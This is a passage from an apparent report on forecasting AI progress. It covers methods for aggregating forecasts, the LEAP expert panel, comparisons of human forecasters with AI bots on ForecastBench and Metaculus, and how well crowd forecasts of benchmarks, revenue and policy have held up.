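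Harms such as fraud, deepfakes and accidents need other indicators. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the press, and the OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents. Neither can count an incident that nobody has made public. If a company's AI system misbehaves during an internal test, the company may be the only one that knows.

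The number of recorded incidents can rise while harm falls. Suppose that 200 serious incidents happen in one year and 10% become public, and that 150 happen the next year and 20% become public. The recorded number rises from 20 to 30, although the true number has fallen by a quarter. A new law requiring companies to report incidents could easily have this effect, as could greater interest from journalists. Growing use also makes the count harder to interpret. If there were twice as many incidents but ten times as many users, each user would face less risk.

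Question writers can reduce these problems by choosing harms that are hard to hide, such as deaths in crashes involving self-driving cars, and dividing the number of deaths by the distance driven. For fraud, an annual survey that asks a random sample of people the same questions would depend less on companies' disclosures, although victims may not know that a scammer used AI. A question about incidents in 2027 should stay open well into 2028, because a company may take months to discover an incident and longer to announce it.

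## Combining many forecasters' answers

Forecasters often disagree even when an indicator has careful resolution criteria. Suppose five people estimate the probability that more than 30% of American firms will be using AI by the end of 2027, and answer 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%. An organiser can combine these into a single forecast anywhere from 10% to 26%, depending on the rule used to combine them.

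| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle forecast | 20% |
| Mean | The sum divided by five | 26% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, turn the result back into a probability | 18% |
| Mean weighted by record | The people who said 10% and 20% have the best records, so each counts three times | 21% |
| Extremised geometric mean | Raise the combined odds to the power 1.5 | 10% |

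The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of the five odds here is 0.224, which converts back to a probability of 0.224 / 1.224, or 18%. Extremising means moving an aggregate away from 50%. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 does this, giving odds of 0.106, or a probability of about 10%.

### When each rule makes sense

The median suits a group that may include careless or overconfident members. If the highest forecaster had said 99% instead of 70%, the median would still be 20%, while the mean would rise from 26% to 32%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that a simple median performs well in many settings. But medians of related answers may be inconsistent. If exactly one of three scenarios must happen, each person's probabilities add up to 100%, and so do the means,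 but the medians may not.

The mean is the right rule when each forecaster relies on a different theory and one of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. With five forecasters whose theories are equally likely to be true, the chance of the event is the average of their five forecasts. The mean is a poor rule for small risks, because it barely changes when a forecaster answers 0.01% instead of 2%.

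The geometric mean of odds, by contrast, would fall from 18% to 7% if the lowest forecaster had said 0.01%. This sensitivity is useful when the forecaster has good reasons, but otherwise it is a serious weakness, and a single forecast of exactly zero would make the aggregate zero. There is also a theoretical argument for this rule. Someone who learns other people's opinions could treat them as evidence and update by the laws of probability. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that geometric averaging can give the same answer as this updating, under certain assumptions. Ordinary averaging can't, except in trivial cases.

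Weighting forecasters by their track records requires enough resolved questions to distinguish skill from luck. It also assumes that skill on those questions carries over to ones that resolve much later.

Extremising makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching slides, uses the example of three people who all say 75%. If each began at even odds and then saw separate evidence that tripled those odds, someone with all three pieces would have odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. Averaging can't reach 96%, because an average is never above the highest forecast. If all three people had read the same article, the right answer would be 75%.

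Satopää (2014) cites a test on international events in which extremising improved averaged forecasts. Averaging suits noisy readings of one true number, such as those from several thermometers, and he takes the improvement as a sign that forecasters' answers are not like this. He is also unhappy with the usual practice of taking an average based on the wrong model and then correcting it ad hoc.

The size of the correction is hard to choose. One analysis put the best power between about 1.2 and 3.9. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively recommends a value from a theoretical result by Eric Neyman, which does not clearly apply to real forecasters but did well on Metaculus data. The same post more hesitantly suggests moving forecasts away from the historical rate of "yes" answers instead of from 50%. The choice of baseline can reverse the direction of the correction. If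 only 10% of similar questions had resolved yes, the five forecasters' 18% would suggest that this case is likelier than usual, and the same power of 1.5 would raise it to 24% instead of lowering it to 10%. Many AI questions are about unusual events, so extremising them away from 50% by default is risky.

### Multiplying before combining

Splitting a question adds another choice. Suppose three people forecast a first event, and then a second event assuming the first has happened.

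| Forecaster | First event | Second event, given the first | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The median of the three products is 0.18. If the organiser takes the median for each event first and then multiplies, the answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Only B believes that. A and C disagree about both events, but they agree on the probability that the organiser wants to know, and combining first throws their agreement away. The other rules do worse:

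| Rule | Multiply, then combine | Combine, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Both 0.28 and 0.32 are higher than any of the three forecasters' own answers. For the mean, the gap has an exact size:

mean of products = product of means + covariance

The covariance is negative here (−0.08) because people who rate the first event as likely rate the second as unlikely. When some people are optimistic about every step and others are pessimistic about every step, the covariance is positive, and combining their answers for each step before multiplying gives too low a mean. The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's premises may have shown some of this pattern, since the product of their medians was 0.2% and their direct estimate was 1%.

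Forecasters can give opposite answers, as A and C do, because they interpret an event differently. If the first event is "AI can do most office work", A may have in mind a lenient standard that AI will probably meet without much effect on the economy, while C may have in mind a strict one that AI will probably miss but that would transform the economy if met. Each forecaster's pair of answers is then reasonable, but combining A's 0.9 with C's 0.9 would describe an AI that is both easy to build and transformative, which neither of them expects.

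Organisers should therefore usually multiply each person's answers first and then combine the products. The exception is a group of specialists. If A designs chips and knows only about the first event, while C is an economist who knows only about the second, it would be reasonable to use 0.9 for both events and get 0.81, because C's 0.2 for the first event would be a layman's guess.

Multiplying each person's answers before combining them is only possible if the same people answer every part. On a public platform, users choose their questions, so the crowds for two consecutive steps may hardly overlap. An organiser who has complete answers and wants to publish a figure for each step can weight each person's conditional forecast by the probability they give the condition. In the example, this lowers the mean conditional forecast for the second event from 0.53 to 0.38, and 0.53 × 0.38 gives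 the correct 0.20. The weighting makes sense because A's answer covers far more of the worlds in which the first event happens than C's does. Medians have no equally simple fix.

### How LEAP surveys its panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could combine forecasts in either order. In its first three surveys, from June 2025, Murphy and colleagues collected complete forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. For comparison, the surveys also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

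Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's recruitment lists joined, though others came through recommendations. Of the people who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18%. When the researchers weighted the answers to match the invitees on these and other traits, the main results hardly changed. This is reassuring about those traits, but weighting can't correct for traits the researchers didn't measure, such as a general distaste for putting numbers on the future.

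The surveys, called waves, go out roughly once a month, each with five or six questions about inputs such as investment, AI capability, adoption, social effects, and whole scenarios. Panelists see past values and the resolution criteria, and write down the reasons for their forecasts. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute plans to continue the surveys for at least three years and to start repeating old questions in the second year.

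When forecasting a quantity, panelists usually give three numbers: their 25th percentile, their 50th percentile (or median) and their 75th percentile. They think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 75% chance of falling below the third. For the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert's answers were 9%, 18% and 28%.

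A range of 9% to 28% could mean that everyone is unsure, or that everyone is sure but they disagree. To separate uncertainty from disagreement, the researchers fit a probability curve to each person's three numbers and average the curves into one pooled distribution. Its variance splits like the variance over scenarios in the economists' survey, but here the two parts are the average of each person's own variance (uncertainty) and the variance of people's means (disagreement).

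If two experts expect 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average variance within each expert's forecast is 25 and the variance between their means is 100, so disagreement makes up 80% of the total variance. If the standard deviations were 20 points, the average variance within each forecast would be 400, and disagreement would make up only 20% of the total.

For work hours in 2030, 53% of the variance came from uncertainty within each expert and 47% from disagreement between experts. Across all questions of this kind, 49% came from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. These splits are approximate because the three numbers each expert gave show little about how likely they think extreme outcomes are, and the rest has to be inferred from a fitted curve. The spread grew from a standard deviation of 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030.

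If disagreement among forecasters accounts for half of the variance, the median alone can mislead. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The pooled distribution shows this disagreement, but it is not the best forecast either. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a badly calibrated one. For the panel's most general questions, which ask people to divide 100% among scenarios, Murphy and colleagues report means so that the answers add up to 100%.

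### ForecastBench and the parity claim

AI systems can also contribute forecasts to the crowd, for a few dollars a question or less. The Forecasting Research Institute tests their forecasts of future events on ForecastBench. Some questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, writes subquestions, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce a final answer. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

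"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15% each. These results are compatible with equal skill, but also with a small human lead that the test was too imprecise to detect. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI victory.

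Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, replied in *Not So Fast*. It made four main objections:

- The superforecasters last took part in July 2024. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute has to adjust scores for difficulty, and the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their usual method.
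- Some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are easy to approach with a database. Few resemble the problems that Good Judgment's clients bring.
- The systems may copy. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

The institute had acknowledged the first problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The second objection is fair about how good superforecasters can be, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about people working alone. The copying of market prices seems the most serious objection for anyone who wants to use AI on new indicators. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system can score well by repeating a good price, but there will be no price to repeat for a newly written question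 about AI in 2030.

Luck may also have helped. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a panelist pointing out that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. In the February 2026 LEAP survey it discusses, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, though many respondents added that beating the score would not mean much.

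### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a more recent comparison in its FutureEval tournaments. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as AI forecasting bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

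| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that two equally good teams would show a gap as large as the latest one 93.5% of the time. This is better evidence that humans and AI are nearly equal than ForecastBench offers, because both sides answered the same questions in the same season. In the spring, Metaculus's 95% interval for the gap was −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions, which rules out a human lead as large as the one in 2025 but not a small one.

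Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer when Metaculus ranked everyone separately, down from the top nine in the spring. That September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches. But he now thinks language models are close to the best people, though he had written a year earlier that they could not compete. Language models have so far been weaker on conditional questions, which link an indicator to a target.

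In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50.

### Why 274 bots can be worse than ten

Large crowds are accurate when their members make different mistakes, which then cancel out. If *n* forecasters have errors with variance *σ*² and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the error of their average has a variance of

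*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance to a tenth of a single forecast's, and averaging 274 reduces it to less than half a percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten reduces it to 55%, and adding more forecasters cannot reduce it below 50%.

When forecasters' errors are correlated, adding less skilled forecasters can make the combined forecast less accurate. Suppose that ten good bots each have an error variance of 1, and that a crowd of 274 bots has an average error variance of 2. If all the errors were independent, the crowd's mean forecast would have an error variance of 0.007, compared with 0.1 for the ten good bots. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the crowd's would be 1.0, compared with 0.55 for the ten. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is for means, whereas Metaculus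 mostly uses medians. Still, it shows how a team of all the bots could do so badly. Taking the median wouldn't help if most of the bots made the same mistake.

Bots are likely to share mistakes. Most competitive bots use one of a few leading language models, which were trained on much the same text. Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots in the spring tournament, and gave them all the same prompt. Many bots also get their news from the same search service, AskNews. If it missed a company's announcement, they would all miss it. Bots that use prediction market prices share any errors in those prices.

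People's errors are also correlated. In the LEAP question on work hours, every panelist saw a baseline of 2% for 2024, taken from an early version of a paper. A later version implied about 4.1%. If the low figure pulled forecasts down, more panelists would not have helped, because they would have seen it too. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so adding people to a team of bots may add less independent judgement than it seems to.

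Dependence also weakens the case for extremising. Ten bots that all forecast 75% after reading the same three articles are closer to one forecaster than to ten, and pushing their combined forecast towards 96% would be a mistake. An organiser can estimate how correlated forecasters' errors are from resolved questions, and extremise less if the correlation is high. This is harder for AI indicators that resolve years from now, since a surprise such as a new way of training models could make everyone wrong in the same direction, even if their errors on last year's questions were nearly independent.

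Some developers deliberately seek out different models or data. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring, takes the median forecast of several companies' models and includes xAI's Grok because its errors tend to differ from the others'. Mantic gives its system data from behind paywalls. Metaculus suggests testing small teams of strong bots with complementary skills, since a top ten chosen by overall score would exclude a bot that is excellent on one subject but poor on the rest.

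## How accurate aggregated forecasts about AI have been

Since 2021, researchers have compared several sets of crowd forecasts about AI with what happened. The crowds usually did better than naive guesses, but they mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. On revenue, public opinion and policy, their errors went in both directions. The record covers only about five years, and many of the questions depend on the same underlying progress, so it provides less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

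### The first benchmark contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for $5,000 per benchmark by predicting the best AI score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

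| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The crowd's forecasts gave a very low probability to scores as high as the actual MATH and MMLU results. The other two results were within the range forecasters thought possible.

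The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model and was released on the day the question closed. Steinhardt was told the timing was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made the crowd look more confident than it was. But Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026 in software without this limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so the limit does not explain all of the crowd's error.

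After that surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reported that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about equally well. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside its range. Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus highest, then AI experts from another tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. This ranking is shaky because it relies on two benchmarks and because the experts and superforecasters had forecast 2024 instead of 2023, so he had to judge them against newer Metaculus forecasts.

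### Low bars and higher ones

In May 2023, Metaculus (2023) reviewed all its resolved AI questions. On 64 yes/no questions, the crowd's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A version that weighted forecasters by their track records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100% scored 0.182.

Metaculus scored 88 questions about quantities or dates by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold. The crowd scored 0.096, and spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172. The extremised version of the crowd forecast did slightly worse than the crowd, at 0.103. One of the researchers explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and that extremising increased that overconfidence.

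A critic had called Metaculus's AI forecasts close to chance, based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied that hard questions produce poor scores even for an ideal forecaster. If an event has a 40% chance of happening, someone who says 40% should expect a score of 0.24. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

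This shows the forecasts were better than guessing, but always saying 50% is easy to beat. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a harder test. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

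Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but not that they beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms had some advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Educated members of the public did far worse.

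### Benchmark scores since 2022

Experts and superforecasters differed more on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
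| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The low forecasts do not seem to come from general scepticism about technology, because the same groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' 0.60 million.

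A crowd that expected rapid AI progress did better on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. It got 421 responses, mostly from people in the early years of an AI career. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

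| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

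Two of the medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. On Cybench, some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would reveal their models' hacking abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, they had argued that companies work hard to raise their scores on this test, and that scores usually climb fast once they pass 50%. Both arguments were sensible, but progress still fell short of the forecast. It is unclear why, since 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

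The survey's success on FrontierMath was partly due to lucky timing. While the survey was being prepared and answered, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low, and those made after it were slightly too high. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected such machines later. The AI Digest has run a second survey for 2026, which nobody can fully score until the year is over.

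### Forecasts overtaken within months

LEAP has asked about longer periods, but AI systems have already matched or exceeded some of its forecasts. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute expects the 2026 question to resolve at 33% or higher.

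The size of this miss is hard to judge. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five, while the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than they had together. With so few problems, the standard error for a score of 33% is large, at about 12 percentage points.

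Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 53% for the same benchmark at the end of 2025. He may be using a different model or set of problems. The experts' forecast was too low by either figure.

Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, scored 18 months of forecasts by himself and others. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it. His figures largely agree with other sources, but some of the errors he reports need caveats.

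- **FrontierMath:** Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score reached about 40% at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI confirms, and Todd gives 94% for September 2026. The later score may come from Epoch's corrected set of problems, but the corrections are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 60 points.
- **The 80% time horizon:** Todd writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. METR's May measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes passed only the public's median. The estimates METR published in November suggest that all three will prove too low.
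- **Work with AI assistance:** According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But they had expected the share to double from the outdated 2% baseline. If the 5.7% uses the same method as the revised baseline of 4.1%, the share grew by only about 40%, so they underestimated the level but overestimated the growth.

The same LEAP survey on time horizons complicates Todd's ranking of the groups. The median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts. They may have learned from their earlier misses, although one question is little evidence of that.

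### Revenue, jobs and policy

Forecast errors have been less consistent on economic and social questions. The first, third and fourth rows of the table come from the AI Digest survey, and the second comes from Todd.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
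| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Will OpenAI raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025? | 30% | Yes |

The 2025 revenue forecast was low partly because the survey showed an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents who expected AI capability to progress rapidly still did not expect customers to pay for it so quickly.

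Revenue forecasts can also err in the other direction. Todd predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and thinks this may be too high. *AI 2027*, by contrast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion.

Earlier forecasts were often too high on measures other than benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The Metaculus forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly below the forecasts, but chance could explain that. Across all 69 questions, the errors cancelled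 out and Prieto found no overall bias.

The forecasts in that tournament were also less accurate than usual for Metaculus. Their average log score, which rewards putting a high probability close to the actual outcome, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved numerical questions. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, the score for spreading the probability evenly. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually much too optimistic. Prieto doubts that some of the measures are very informative about AI, since one of them tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

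Forecasters have also made a few errors about policy. Foretell's crowd expected US defence spending on AI to rise above its trend, but it fell below. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters have done much better on AI capability than on politics and culture. Her examples are scenarios by individuals and small teams, so they are not direct evidence about crowds. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots turning into agents, but he expected much more AI propaganda than there has been. *AI 2027* forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete independently.

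Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. This is a weaker success than it sounds, because a forecast of no change is often right over a short period. But some forecasters had a reason to expect little change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because regulation and physical obstacles delay its use. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which need approval city by city.

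Individuals have overestimated AI progress by much more than crowds have. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, quotes David Patterson as seeing "zero chance" that the next year would end without AI able to do all jobs. No such AI exists. The same collection quotes Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year. His forecast now looks much more accurate.

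### A 5% chance of solving a famous problem

The most striking miss of 2026, if it was a miss, was in mathematics. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

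On September 8, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved the problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. The system's proof shows that it can, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

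A proof in Lean leaves much less room for a hidden error, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem. Quanta Magazine headlined its 2026 article *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, but two days after the announcement, nobody had independently verified the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. In late October, Todd wrote that formal validation could take several years. A dispute over credit with two mathematicians who had worked on a related problem doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

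The 5% forecast's score therefore depends on the resolution criteria. If a correct proof announced in 2026 is enough, the question will probably resolve yes and the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. If the Clay Institute has to accept the proof by the end of the year, the question will almost certainly resolve no and the forecast will score 0.0025, close to the best possible. If someone has to receive the prize, the question might never resolve yes, since OpenAI does not intend to claim it.

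Even if the proof fails, forecasters probably underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. By October, OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and finding something new.

### Thirty questions that count as three

Hundreds of AI questions have resolved, but they provide less evidence of forecasters' skill than the same number of independent questions would, because AI outcomes tend to move together. A better method of training models can raise scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity within months, and increase revenue too. A forecaster who didn't foresee the method will be wrong about all of these outcomes.

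If the errors on *n* questions have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the average error is as informative as the average over this number of independent questions:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Thirty questions with a correlation of 0.3 count as 30 / 9.7, or about three, independent questions. Adding more hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. The same arithmetic applies to bots that share mistakes, except that here the errors are shared across questions instead of forecasters.

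The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The 152 questions in Metaculus's review would count as about three independent questions at a correlation of 0.3, but as 18 at 0.05. Their correlation may well be low, because they covered subjects from export bans to the popularity of research fields. Four benchmark questions about the same year are probably much more correlated.

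Correlation also makes it harder to tell bad forecasts from bad luck. Suppose forecasters give each of 30 events a 20% chance, so they expect six to happen, but 12 do. If the events were independent and the forecasts calibrated, 12 or more would happen only about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between events, the standard deviation of the number that happen rises from 2.2 to 6.8, so 12 would be unremarkable. Metaculus's simulation of a calibrated crowd treated its 64 questions as independent, so the true range of plausible scores is wider than Metaculus reported.

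The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament show how much correlation between results can matter. They gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence against the forecasts. If they were as closely linked as possible, so that an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3%, and the four results would amount to one bad miss.

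The choice of questions also affects the forecasters' track record. People who write AI questions often prefer benchmarks where current systems do badly but could soon improve. Companies then compete for high scores on the best-known ones. Progress on these benchmarks may be faster than on neglected problems, such as making image recognition hard to fool, where the Hypermind crowd predicted more progress than occurred.

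Scoring forecasts early also overstates the share of misses that are underestimates. Todd published his assessment in October 2026, although several of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast of a record score can be shown to be too low at any time, because records don't fall, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. Some overestimates should therefore appear in January.

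### Missed medians and poor calibration

Calibrated forecasters expect half of all results to land above their medians, so a single result above a crowd's median forecast does not show that the crowd was badly calibrated. A crowd is badly calibrated if results fall outside its stated ranges more often than those ranges imply.

About a third of the AI Digest respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the survey's seven numerical questions, 77% of these ranges (702 of 906) contained the result, close to the intended 80%. The share was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 76.5% on FrontierMath, but only 58% on revenue. On Cybench it was 70%, even though the median forecast was 20 points too low.

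That total is less impressive than it looks because the 906 ranges concern only seven outcomes, five of which were benchmark scores in the same year. If one more AI company had doubled its revenue or one benchmark had stalled, more than a hundred correct ranges could have been wrong at once.

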